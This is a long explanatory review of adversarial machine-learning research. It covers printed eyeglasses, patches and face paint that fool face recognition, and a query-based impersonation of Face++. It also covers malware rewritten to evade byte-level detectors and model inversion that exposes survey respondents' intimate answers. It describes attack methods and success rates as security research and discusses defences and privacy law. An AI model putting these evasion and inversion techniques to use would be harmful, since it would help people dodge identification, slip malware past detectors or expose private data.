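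The eyeglasses sometimes also fooled networks they were not designed for. The team took the video frames from the worn trials that had fooled one kind of network and ran them through the other. Of those that had fooled the 2016 family, 44% to 52% also fooled OpenFace, while 20% to 28% of those that had fooled OpenFace also fooled the 2016 family. An attacker without access to the real system could therefore design eyeglasses against a different network and might succeed, but her chances would be better if she guessed right about which network to use.

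To test one defence, the researchers trained a separate network to detect altered images. On people it had never seen, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms. They then trained the generator to fool both the detector and the face-recognition network. In digital tests, dodging still worked every time, and impersonation worked in at least 90% of attempts. Fooling both networks made the frames look slightly less real to people.

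### Attacks and defences by other groups

Sharif's team had tried two kinds of network. In *On adversarial patches*, Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) attacked a strong public network trained with ArcFace, a method that many later studies also target. They printed patches that a person could wear on the nose, the forehead or a pair of glasses, and made the network give a name they had chosen instead of the right one.

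Other researchers have attacked face recognition with a sticker on a hat, specially designed makeup and patterns of light projected onto the face, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). In a study with 50 people, the projector attack fooled two open-source systems and one commercial one. *Face De-Identification* (2026), another survey, attributes part of the move away from glasses to the small area that frames cover. Later methods also simulate the camera in more detail. Sharif's team shifted the frames by a few pixels, while these methods model how a sticker bends on skin or rebuild the whole face in three dimensions and render it under different lights.

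Defending against the glasses was difficult at first. The usual defence is adversarial training, which teaches a network using altered pictures and their correct labels. The standard version uses tiny changes spread over the whole image, whereas the glasses make large changes in a small area. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) describes a digital rerun of the 2016 attack against networks defended this way. When the attack was strong enough, the networks identified fewer than 40% of faces correctly.

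Training a face recognition network on altered faces can help it resist the eyeglass attack, but the defender has to guess what an attacker will wear. One such defence covers a rectangle of each training face with an adversarial pattern. *FACESEC* (2021) reports that this improved the robustness of a network from the 2016 family to the eyeglass attack by 80%, but failed when the attacker put the pattern on a face mask.

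Some systems have a separate anti-spoofing check for whether a live face is in front of the camera. In tests with volunteers wearing printed 3D faces, *AdvFAS* (2023) found that such checks offer some protection against disguises that fool the recognition step. However, other researchers have made 3D-printed faces that get past both the check and the recognition step.

### Tests on current face recognition

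The newest tests use networks that turn each photograph into a list of numbers, rather than choosing from a fixed list of names. The system treats two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. A wearer trying to avoid recognition has to push the similarity to her own stored photograph below the system's threshold, while one trying to impersonate someone else has to raise the similarity to that person's photograph above it, which is hard when the threshold is strict.

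Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a grey forehead patch without using gradients. Their program starts with a blank patch, tries 32 random soft-edged spots in each round, and keeps the one that lowers the similarity most. The search takes about 10,000 to 20,000 queries to a copy of an ArcFace network. The same patch is meant to work for everyone.

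Ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, an older Google design that the team had not used to make the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. But FaceNet is easy to confuse, because on digital images a piece of another person's forehead in the same place fooled it 68% of the time, compared with 6% for ArcFace. The trial with people wearing the patch did not include this comparison, so the ArcFace figure is better evidence that the pattern itself works. The strip just above the eyebrows, close to where glasses sit, produced almost the whole effect.

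Attackers had less success in a larger trial. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) searched for simple stripes and chevrons that anyone could paint on their face in five to ten minutes. They took 1,120 photographs of 20 people, in good and constant light, and tested them on ten networks. Without paint, the networks matched faces with 99.5% accuracy on average. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9%, and the best pattern reduced it to 80.2%.

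The average covers networks that performed very differently. Accuracy fell to 55% and 49% on two versions of FaceNet, but stayed between 91% and 94% on three transformers, a newer kind of network that compares every part of an image with every other part. An 18-layer network held at 97% while a 50-layer relative fell to 80%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. For the protester in Bauer's example, who fails if one camera recognises her once, even the best of these patterns would be little use against the stronger networks.

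In the same study, the team had ChatGPT's image generator add the patterns to photographs before painting anyone. With the best pattern, average accuracy fell to 26% on those pictures, compared with 80% on real faces. The simulation ranked the patterns correctly, so it is useful for choosing which one to print or paint, but it would be a poor basis for estimating the danger. Accuracy was about two points higher for people who kept their ordinary glasses on, which casts doubt on the idea that covering the eyes is enough to confuse a current system.

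In a third trial, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed a pattern on a phone instead of printing it. They computed the pattern on three public networks and tested it on a commercial face-recognition camera whose workings they could not see. Five volunteers held a phone showing the pattern near their mouths. The camera failed to identify them correctly in 48% to 56% of 125 trials per method, compared with 24% to 28% for older patterns shown on the same screen. A black or white screen, or a random pattern, did not prevent recognition.

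The researchers argue that a phone makes the smoothness term from 2016 unnecessary because a screen can show sharp detail that a printer cannot, but their own camera results don't support this. The version that kept the term had 70 successes, and the version without it had 60. With five volunteers the difference may be chance, but nothing suggests that dropping the term helped. A person holding a patterned phone in front of her mouth is also easy to notice, so this attack meets a weaker standard than the one Sharif's team set.

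All three trials tested dodging. For impersonation, *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports a 27% success rate for adversarial patches on a standard collection of celebrity faces. That is far below the 2019 average for worn frames, though the 2019 networks had at most 143 people to choose from and the wearers could change targets. No participants in the 2025 and 2026 trials wore adversarial eyeglass frames, so it is unknown how well the 2019 designs would work against a current transformer.

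## Studies with human judges and working programs: what an attack must preserve

Eyeglass frames that fool a face-recognition network can still fail as an attack, because a guard who notices something odd can stop the wearer. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues called inconspicuousness subjective and put off testing it with people. They did the testing for their 2019 paper.

### Whether people take the frames for real ones

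Sharif and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The team told participants it was developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns. Each person saw 30 pairs of glasses in random order, 15 with real designs and 15 with attack designs, and marked each design as real or as the work of an algorithm. All the frames had the same shape and differed only in colouring.

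The real designs, which the generator had learned from, also looked somewhat artificial, and people marked them as real only 61% of the time. The team therefore called attack frames inconspicuous if people marked them as real about as often as they did the real designs.

| Frames | Marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| Generator, all designs | 47% |
| Generator, for edited photographs | 49% |
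| Generator, for printing and wearing | 45% |
| Generator, also meant to fool an attack detector | 43% |
| Generator, meant to work for many people | 38% |
| 2016 method, for edited photographs | 31% |
| 2016 method, with a cap on the change to each pixel | 30% |
| 2016 method, for printing and wearing | 34% |

As a group, the generated frames missed the standard by 14 points, though they came much closer than the 2016 patterns. Frames that had to meet extra requirements, such as working for many wearers, looked less real.

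An attacker needs only one good pair of glasses, so the average understates what she could achieve. People marked the best 26% of the generator's designs for edited photographs as real more than 60% of the time, matching the better half of the real designs. Among the designs for printing, 14% did that well. She would still have to identify these designs and find one that also fooled the network.

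The 47% does not measure how often a guard would be fooled. The participants were looking for artificial patterns, so they were probably more suspicious than a passer-by. But they saw flat pictures of frames with no face behind them, so they would have missed anything that looks odd only on a person.

### Measuring change with a norm

Most research on adversarial examples uses a formula where this study used people. It compares an original picture x with an altered picture x̂ by means of an Lp norm:

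‖x − x̂‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. The limiting cases L0 and L∞ are also common. L0 counts the values that changed, and L∞ is the largest change to any one value. Suppose a picture has 10,000 values between 0 and 1. Changing one of them from 0 (black) to 1 (white) gives an L0, L2 and L∞ of 1. Shifting all of them by 0.01 also gives an L2 of 1, but an L0 of 10,000 and an L∞ of 0.01.

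An altered picture counts as an adversarial example if the network labels the original correctly, labels the altered version differently, and the distance between the two is no more than a chosen limit, ε. The limit is meant to ensure that the two pictures look alike to a person. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that pictures within the limit can look different to a person, and pictures beyond it can look alike. The work was part of a project led by Bauer and Fredrikson. According to CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), one aim of the project was to measure how far attackers can evade a classifier through "practically realizable, inconspicuous attacks".

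Two pictures can look alike even when the norm of the difference between them is large. Logan Engstrom and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted small photographs, and a network then called a dog a cat and a horse a truck. People see almost the same picture, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values changed, at least one of them by 0.87 out of a possible 1. Networks hardened against small-norm changes failed on such pictures.

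### Close by the formula, different to the eye

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people, one for each norm, to show that a small norm is also not sufficient for two pictures to look alike. Two pictures can be alike in many ways, which makes it hard to ask people how similar they are, so the team asked one group what the original showed and another what the altered version showed. If one group calls the original a 4 and the other calls the altered version a 9, the pictures cannot look the same.

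In each study, one group saw unaltered pictures and another saw pictures altered to fool a network but not people. A third saw pictures altered by a similar amount to mislead both. For the L0 study, a member of the team made the third group's pictures by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels of a handwritten digit as possible while seeing the network's answers. For the other two norms, the team used gradient descent with SSIM, a measure of image quality that tends to agree with human ratings. They raised SSIM to keep a picture recognisable and lowered it to make one hard to recognise.

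Each person labelled 25 small pictures, choosing from ten possible answers, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Norm | Pictures | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Handwritten digits | Under 5% of pixels, on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

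The hand-edited digits had about 35 of their 784 pixels changed, and people got them wrong more often than if they had guessed. On average, they rated their certainty at 4.19 out of 5. If somebody has turned a 4 into a 9, the network is right to call it a 9, and training it to answer 4 teaches it to make a mistake. Under the usual definition, though, each of these pictures is an adversarial example that the network gets wrong.

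The result is strongest for L0. For L2, the team found no published limit below which people notice no change, so they chose 6 themselves and justified it by the 89%. For L∞, a change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, and it lowered people's accuracy by 12 points even when nobody was trying to mislead them. The researchers acknowledged that a tighter limit might have kept people from being misled, though it might also have stopped the attacks from working. They claimed only that the limits in use allowed visible adversarial examples, not that the examples in earlier papers were visible.

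Other formulas have the same problem. When the team swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the result scored 0.95 out of 1 on SSIM against the original. Adding uniform noise, which leaves the person recognisable, scored 0.87, and the slightly turned horse scored only 0.36. Combining formulas does not automatically help. Requiring a picture to pass two rules still excludes the turned horse if one of them wrongly rejects it, and accepting a picture that passes either rule still admits the swapped face if one of them wrongly accepts it.

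Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, pointed to a similar problem a few months later in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018). He searched for the closest pairs of handwritten digits from different classes and found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels. He thought L∞ worked better than the other norms, because a small L∞ limit still permits changes that are large in those norms.

### Whether any attacker needs a small change

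Researchers still use norms despite these objections, partly because norms are precise. Goodfellow describes them in his slides as convenient to implement and to study mathematically. If two teams attack the same network with the same norm and the same ε, they can compare their results directly. Researchers can also use norms to prove that a classifier is safe, whereas no such proof is available when the requirement is that a guard will not notice the attack. In the earlier example of a unit that adds 10,000 inputs, a limit of 0.01 on each input keeps the sum from moving by more than 100. A classifier that relies on this sum, and whose right answer leads by more than 100, is therefore safe against every picture within the limit, including those that nobody has thought of.

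Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, replied that defining an attacker precisely does little for security if it is the wrong attacker. Goodfellow was a co-author, although an earlier paper of his had helped make L∞ the usual norm. The group found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may change it only within a norm limit. They then looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling example.

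They instead asked what each attacker must preserve. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but his viewers will put up with cropping or a strange border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone has to fool only the phone's lock. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern and works in any light.

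Gilmer and colleagues classed attacks on face-recognition cameras watched by a guard as "non-suspicious input". The attacker may look however she likes, as long as she looks like a real person with her face uncovered. The guard has never seen her without the disguise, so he can't tell how much it changes her face. Sharif's team had set a similar requirement in 2016, and their participants judged the frames by this standard when they looked at one pair at a time, with no original for comparison.

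Even so, Gilmer and colleagues doubted that an attacker would use the eyeglasses at a checkpoint where she must pass as a particular person. They argued that she would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which would fool the guard as well as the camera. The guard might also compare her with the picture that the system returns. This objection is fair for impersonation at a guarded door but weaker for dodging. A shopper who wants to avoid recognition gains nothing by resembling somebody else, and she could explain glasses more easily than a mask.

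The criticism of norms seems right about security and weaker about everything else. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are other reasons to study small changes, such as understanding how networks generalise. Precise norms also helped researchers expose bad work. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than claimed, and claims about what looks suspicious would have been harder to refute. They saw the repeated failures as a reason to distrust the field's reliance on one number.

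Researchers still use norms. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which concerns the norm that adds up all the changes, cites the 2018 user studies. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists fake eyeglasses among the attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically, and considers any single, easily defined kind of change probably insufficient.

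An attack need not start from an original picture. In the 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues also trained generators to draw, from scratch, handwritten digits that a network would misread. From 600,000 drawings they kept the 8.34% that fooled the network, which had been right on 99.48% of ordinary test digits. They then kept the tenth of those that a program rated most legible, leaving 5,004. These differed from one another almost as much as real digits do, and no norm limit applies to them because there is no original to compare them with. The team judged them readable but did not test this with participants, a check that their 2018 paper recommends.

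Human judgements are too slow to use at every step of gradient descent, so a formula, or a network trained on examples of real glasses, has to guide the search. People can then check the results. It took such a check to find that capping the change to each pixel did not make the 2016 frames look more real.

### Programs that must still run

Some attacks must meet a condition that is easier to check than whether a guard would be suspicious. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019) is a study of programs that detect malware, or harmful software, by reading a file's raw bytes without running it. Keane Lucas was at Carnegie Mellon, and Bauer and Reiter were again among the co-authors. The attacker wants to alter a harmful program that the detector catches so that the detector misses it. She may have white-box access to the detector, or black-box access that gives her only the estimated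 probability that a file is malicious. She cannot tamper with the training data. The altered program must take the same inputs, produce the same outputs and make the same requests to the operating system in the same order.

The size of a change, as measured by a norm, cannot be used to judge whether a program still works, because changing one byte can make it useless and a careful rewrite can change many bytes without altering its behaviour.

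Earlier attacks had mostly added bytes that the program never uses. These attacks worked well, but a defender can blank out the unused bytes before the detector reads the file. Lucas's team replaced the working instructions with others that have the same effect, which a defender cannot simply delete. They tested 100 malicious programs against each of three networks. Two of the networks, which the team had trained on programs first seen in 2020, classified about 99% of test files correctly.

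Random rewriting got at most four of the 100 programs past any network. When the attacker used the network's gradient to choose among the rewrites, the strongest versions got nearly every program past each network in at least one of ten attempts, while increasing file size by no more than 5%. With black-box access, 95%, 92% and 59% of the programs got through, depending on the network. So 99% accuracy on ordinary files was a poor guide to accuracy on files altered on purpose.

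These figures matter only if the altered programs still work. The rewriting rules are designed to preserve behaviour, but the team also checked. They altered ten harmless programs, including a file-search tool, and tried them by hand. They altered a stress-testing program and confirmed that its own tests still passed. They also ran ten altered pieces of malware in a sandbox, an isolated computer for watching what software does, and found that each tried to reach the same servers, files and settings as before.

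People can disagree about a pair of glasses, but whether an altered program still contacts the same server can be checked directly. The test covers only what the program does while it is being observed, and ten pieces of malware are a small sample. If a few of the untested programs had broken, the team would still have counted them as successes.

The team also sent altered versions of 95 other malicious programs to VirusTotal, which scans files with 68 commercial anti-virus products. The number of products that detected the median program fell from 55 to between 33 and 36, depending on the version of the attack. Random rewriting alone lowered the number to 43, so more than half of the drop probably came from products that look for fixed patterns, and the rest from the guided attack. One well-known product that advertises machine learning failed to detect 85% of the files from one version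 of the attack. About half of the products still detected the median program, but a typical computer runs only one.

Gilmer and colleagues had thought it implausible that malware writers would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen file. Lucas's team dropped the small-change rule but still began with an existing program and kept its behaviour identical. A real malware writer could write a new program that does the same harm in another way, so the attack may understate what a determined attacker can do. But many products also watch programs while they run, and rewriting that preserves behaviour should not affect that check. Lucas and colleagues recommended combining learned detectors with methods that do not use machine learning.

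### Training detectors on altered programs

Adversarial training was at first too slow for malware classifiers, because it needs a great many altered programs and each took between 30 seconds and a few hours to make. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) sped up the attacks and spread the work over 13 servers, which cut one pass through the training data from several months to between one and ten days.

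Training against the strongest form of rewriting cut its success from 90% to 5%. For a milder form, success fell from 26% to 6%, and for an older attack that adds unused bytes, from 84% to 30%. Random rewriting had not helped the attacker, and adding randomly rewritten programs to the training data did not help the defence. An earlier defence, which hides a random quarter of the file from the detector, had cut the success of one attack only from 86% to 65%. It also reduced the share of ordinary malware caught from 96% to 56%, at a setting that flags one harmless file in a thousand.

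The 5% applies to an attacker who uses the same kind of rewriting that the defender trained against. Lucas and colleagues found that training on one attack could weaken others by up to 65%, and that a detector trained on all three did nearly as well against each as the best specialised one. They did not test it against any new kind of rewriting. The defence of face recognition against eyeglasses had the same weakness and failed when the attacker switched to a face mask.

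The team also tried altering the bytes that most affected the detector's answer, without regard to whether the program would still run. Training on these broken files gave some protection against all three attacks, though far less than full adversarial training did. Training examples apparently do not have to be working programs, as an attacker's files do, and broken ones take much less computation to make. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addressed how to reduce the computation needed for robust training.

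## Tests on commercial services, and evidence from real attackers

In most of these studies, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves. The anti-virus test was an exception, because Lucas's team tested other companies' products and could not see inside them. Two of the best-known papers also include tests on commercial services. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues attacked models that other users had published on BigML, and in 2016 Sharif and colleagues tried to fool the face-recognition service Face++.

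### Survey answers in a published decision tree

BigML's customers upload a table of data, and the service trains a model on it, typically a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record, and each result determines the next test. It then predicts the most common outcome among the training records that took the same path. Owners can share their trees in BigML's gallery, free or for a fee per query.

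Fredrikson's team chose decision trees built from two surveys whose answers were public, so that it could check its guesses. The news site FiveThirtyEight had commissioned the first in 2014 to see whether risk-takers like their steak cooked differently. That survey also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner, and the team kept the 332 people who had answered both questions. The second was part of the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and covered 16,127 people who had said how happy their marriage was and whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. In both cases the attacker knows most of a person's other answers and tries to infer the intimate one.

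BigML always shows the attacker how common each answer is and how often the decision tree confuses one outcome with another. If the tree's owner allows white-box access, BigML also shows the tree itself and the number of training records that followed each path.

The black-box attack uses the warfarin method but replaces the bell curve with BigML's confusion matrix. Suppose the tree predicts how people like their steak, and Ben knows all of Ana's answers except the one about cheating. He runs the tree with each possible answer, "Yes" and "No", and checks which prediction better fits how she likes her steak. If both predictions are the same, he learns nothing and guesses "No", the more common answer.

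Ben can learn much more from the path counts. In an invented example, 60 of 300 respondents admitted cheating, and the tree splits on cheating first. Ana's other answers fit one path on the "Yes" side, which 12 people followed, and one on the "No" side, which three people followed. If Ana took the survey, she is one of those 15 people, so a guess of "Yes" has an 80% chance of being right.

The team's formula for this gives each possible answer v the weight

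W(v) = Pr[x₁ = v] × Σ pᵢφᵢ(v) / Σ pⱼφⱼ(v)

Here Pr[x₁ = v] is how common answer v is, and pᵢ is the share of training records that followed path i. The factor φᵢ(v) is 1 if someone who gave answer v could have followed that path, and 0 otherwise. In the paper both sums run from 1 to m, so taken literally they cancel, and the attacker would always guess "No". But the researchers use m both for the number of paths in the whole tree and for the number that fit what the attacker knows. The formula makes sense if the upper sum covers only the paths that fit Ana's known answers and the lower sum covers every path. The ratio then estimates how common her other answers are among people who answered v. In the example, "Yes" gets 0.2 × 12/60 = 0.04 and "No" gets 0.8 × 3/240 = 0.01, so "Yes" is again 80% likely.

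The table shows results for the trees that other people published. Precision is the share of the attacker's "Yes" guesses that were right, and recall is the share of the real "Yes" answers that the attacker found.

| Attacker | Steak survey: precision | Recall | Accuracy | Marriage survey: precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 100% | 21.1% | 86.4% | 100% | 0.7% | 80.3% |
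| Black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% | 85.8% | 38.8% | 1.0% | 80.0% |
| Always guesses "No" | none | 0% | 82.9% | none | 0% | 82.0% |
| Tree trained to predict the intimate answer | 100% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 61.5% | 2.3% | 80.3% |

In the steak survey, these percentages correspond to about 57 people who had admitted cheating. Both attackers found 12 of them, and the black-box attacker also wrongly accused two others. In the marriage survey, the white-box attacker found about 22 of some 3,200 people who had watched an X-rated film. The black-box attacker accused about 80 people, but about 50 of them had said "No".

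On the marriage survey, the paper reports lower accuracy for the white-box attack than for always guessing "No". That cannot be right if the attack's precision was 100%, because an attacker who says "Yes" only when it is true can't do worse than one who never says it. The other figures in the column are consistent if about 80.2% of people answered "No", so the 82.0% reported for always guessing "No" is probably an error. The attack was then about as accurate overall as guessing, but it exposed about 22 people's "Yes" answers with certainty.

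Unlike the warfarin formula, the trees revealed far more about the people in their training data than about other people. The team trained 100 trees on random halves of the data and ran the attack on people in both halves. Precision was up to 70 points higher for people in the training half, and recall up to 20 points higher. (Elsewhere the paper says that being in the steak data improved precision 593 times and recall 371 times. That doesn't fit these gains, so the researchers probably meant per cent.) A path that only a few people followed describes those people and may reveal little about anybody else.

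Ben would still have to know that Ana took the survey, and know most of her answers. The team downloaded the trees and ran the attacks on its own computer to spare BigML's servers, so the experiment didn't test whether the company would have noticed. There might have been little to notice, because the black-box attack needed only four queries per person on the steak survey and two on the marriage survey. A query limit low enough to stop it would also stop ordinary customers.

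Fredrikson's team also tried a simple defence. A training program normally chooses where each question appears in a tree. The team changed a standard program so that it considered the cheating question only at one chosen level, from first to twelfth. For each level, they trained trees on 100 random samples of the steak data. The attack was weakest when the question came near the top or the bottom. The trees used it most often at the eighth level, about six times as often as at the twelfth. By the twelfth level the program had usually stopped adding questions, so for many people the attacker had no evidence to use.

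The defence worked best when the trees asked the question first. Their own predictions were then most accurate, and the attack was only 1% more accurate than guessing "No". But accuracy is a poor measure of this defence, because a small gain can still expose people. The attack on the published steak tree beat guessing by only 3.5 points, yet it exposed 12 people without a mistake, so one point could still mean about three people. The team tested the defence on a single small survey and did not try an attack designed to get around it.

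### A hundred queries to Face++

Face++ let customers upload labelled photographs, trained a recognition model on them and answered queries over the internet with the three most likely names and their scores. Sharif and colleagues report that Face++ had scored over 97.3% on the Labeled Faces in the Wild benchmark, slightly below their own starting network. They uploaded the photographs they had used for their ten-person network. The attacker could see only the service's answers.

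Dodging turned out to be too easy to study. When the team added glasses with random colours to the photographs, the service immediately got several names wrong. They therefore concentrated on impersonation, using a search that needs no gradient. It starts with 25 pairs of glasses in random, smoothly varying colours and gives each the value

rank × (top score / target's score)

If Ana comes second with a score of 0.2 and the top name has 0.6, the value is her rank times the ratio of the two scores, or 2 × 3 = 6. It falls to 1 when she comes first. After each round, the program moves every design towards its own best version so far and, more strongly, towards the best design found by any of the 25. This technique, called particle swarm optimization, imitates a flock of birds.

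Every design that leaves Ana out of the three names gets the same value of 50, so the search has nothing to guide it. The program then tries to impersonate someone who is on the list, since Ana may appear along the way. If she does, it switches to her.

The team chose four pairs of people, two at random and two because the target was not among the three most likely matches for the original photograph. They ran the search three times on each pair, and all 12 runs succeeded.

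| Person in the photograph | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Bauer | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Bhagavatula | 134 |
| A colleague | Sharif | 25 |
| The same colleague | Clive Owen | 59 |

Each round uses 25 queries, one per design. An average of 25 therefore suggests that every attempt succeeded in the first round, with one of the random starting designs. The target in that case was Sharif, the only person in the training photographs who wore glasses. The researchers suspected that this had made their own ten-person network likely to identify anyone in glasses as him. Face++ was trained on the same photographs, so almost any glasses may have made it more likely to identify the wearer as Sharif.

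Estimating the gradient for a single step on a photograph of this kind would have taken about 300,000 queries. Face++ gave each user 50,000 free queries a month, and the hardest of the four attacks used about 0.3% of that allowance. Sharif's team concluded that limiting queries will not always stop such an attack.

A limit of 50,000 queries would not stop the attack, but a lock that used Face++ could allow only three attempts, and the test doesn't show how the attack would fare against it. The researchers owned the account, so they could send as many pictures as they needed. An attacker would have to show his glasses to the camera at the door. The worn frames cost 22 cents a pair, so 109 pairs would come to about $24, but he would have to try them all on in front of the lock. He could instead open his own account, train a model on photographs of the same people and hope that the resulting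 glasses also fooled the lock. The team did not try this.

The test also had no minimum score, which an operator would normally set, so an impersonation succeeded whenever the target's name came first. On the team's own networks, such a threshold had completely stopped two of six impersonations using physical glasses. The Face++ glasses were only digital images, and printing them could have spoiled the colours. Still, the result shows that a company can't make a face-recognition model safe just by keeping its parameters secret.

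Later researchers reported that attacks on many kinds of image classifiers succeeded over 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on cloud services and found them less effective than the research papers had claimed. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency. The 2016 test covered four pairs of faces on one service, which is too few to show how well the attacks work on commercial services in general.

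### What real attackers do

By 2023 researchers had published thousands of papers on attacking machine-learning models, but the people who run such models remained sceptical. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), from universities and industry, tried to explain why. They reviewed recent papers from leading conferences and presented three case studies using material from large companies.

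One of these concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the case in its guide to attacks on machine learning. The detector combines several models that analyze different aspects of a page's image, and sends pages it can't classify confidently to human analysts. Among 4,600 pages sent to analysts, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 that attackers had altered to evade detection by cropping, masking or blurring images. None of the attackers seemed to have computed the best change to make.

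This is direct evidence, which is rare on this subject, but the sample includes only pages on which the detector's result was uncertain. If a skilled attacker had altered a page so that the detector confidently classified it as harmless, the page would not have been among the 4,600. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but not whether anyone uses better ones successfully.

Fraud against face recognition looks similar. According to NIST, ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The figure excludes any attempts the company missed. In 2022 US prosecutors described a New Jersey man who had used wigs when verifying fake driving licences through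 ID.me as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud. The wigs presumably kept the system from noticing that the same man was behind several identities.

None of these people needed the eyeglasses. Someone who forges a licence can also choose the photograph on it, so his face doesn't have to match a stranger's. An online check also has no passers-by, which removes the main reason for hiding the attack in an ordinary object. Gilmer and colleagues predicted in 2018 that an impostor would prefer a good mask to glasses with a computed pattern, and the ID.me cases fit that prediction fairly well.

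MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. Some entries sound more like the laboratory work. Researchers found a change that got malware past Cylance's learned detector, and others trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email filter to work out how to beat the real one. But NIST classes these as demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

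The same pattern holds for systems that look for intruders in network traffic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) repeats that Apruzzese's group could not identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the group for the same point. It adds that an outsider cannot read the detector's parameters or send it test queries, and cannot freely change the measurements it uses because they depend on one another. Both papers rely on Apruzzese's work for the claim about real attackers, so neither adds independent observations. The 2026 paper also uses the claim to argue that resource-intensive defences are not worthwhile.

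There is even less evidence of real attacks on privacy. In *Algorithms that Remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) knew of no documented case of model inversion or membership inference outside research. That is weak evidence that nobody had done it, because someone who downloads a published decision tree and inverts it on a laptop leaves no sign beyond the download. The ID.me fraudsters, by contrast, left pictures of themselves and payment records.

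A company deciding what to fix first should probably start with masks, forged documents and blurred logos. Laboratory attacks are a poor guide to how often anyone will try them, but they are still useful for finding out how a system fails against the best attacker. NIST gives this reason for studying white-box attacks despite their very strong assumptions.

### Whether a model is personal data

Lawyers began discussing model inversion without waiting for a real case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Companies had usually treated a trained model as their own intellectual property, and many preferred trading models to trading the training data because it raised fewer privacy problems. Veale and colleagues argued that a model vulnerable to inversion might itself be personal data.

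They compared such a model with pseudonymised data, in which the holder has replaced names with codes and keeps the key separately. The GDPR still counts this as personal data. An invertible model is like the coded records, and whatever the attacker already knows about people is like the key. In the *Breyer* case, the EU's Court of Justice had held that data can be personal even if someone other than its holder has the information needed to identify the person. The test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

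Their definition requires inversion to recover facts about people in the training data more accurately than one could infer the same facts about people outside it. The steak tree clearly meets this definition, while the warfarin formula, with a gap of 3 points, barely does.

If an invertible model is personal data, its owner takes on duties that are hard to fulfil. A company that buys one might have to publish where it came from. A person could ask to be erased from it, which usually means retraining it, although removing one person seldom changes the model much. A person might also be able to object to any use of the model, which Veale and colleagues thought would probably be disproportionate. Selling an invertible model without a legal basis could count as a data breach.

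They had reservations about their own conclusion, calling it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw, since a model can harm people without being invertible. They also expected that people would find it hard to prove that a model leaks, because someone else would usually hold the data needed for the attack. They mistakenly reported that both the white-box and the black-box attacks on survey models produced no false positives. The black-box attacker was wrong about 14% of the people he accused in one survey and 61% in the other. This doesn't affect the legal argument, which needs only one working attack.

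On 17 December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which issues common guidance for the EU's national privacy regulators, answered the Irish regulator's question about when an AI model counts as anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* states that training does not always make personal data anonymous, and tells regulators to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about the people it was trained on directly from the model, and that its answers to queries reveal such data, even by accident. These correspond roughly to white-box and black-box access.

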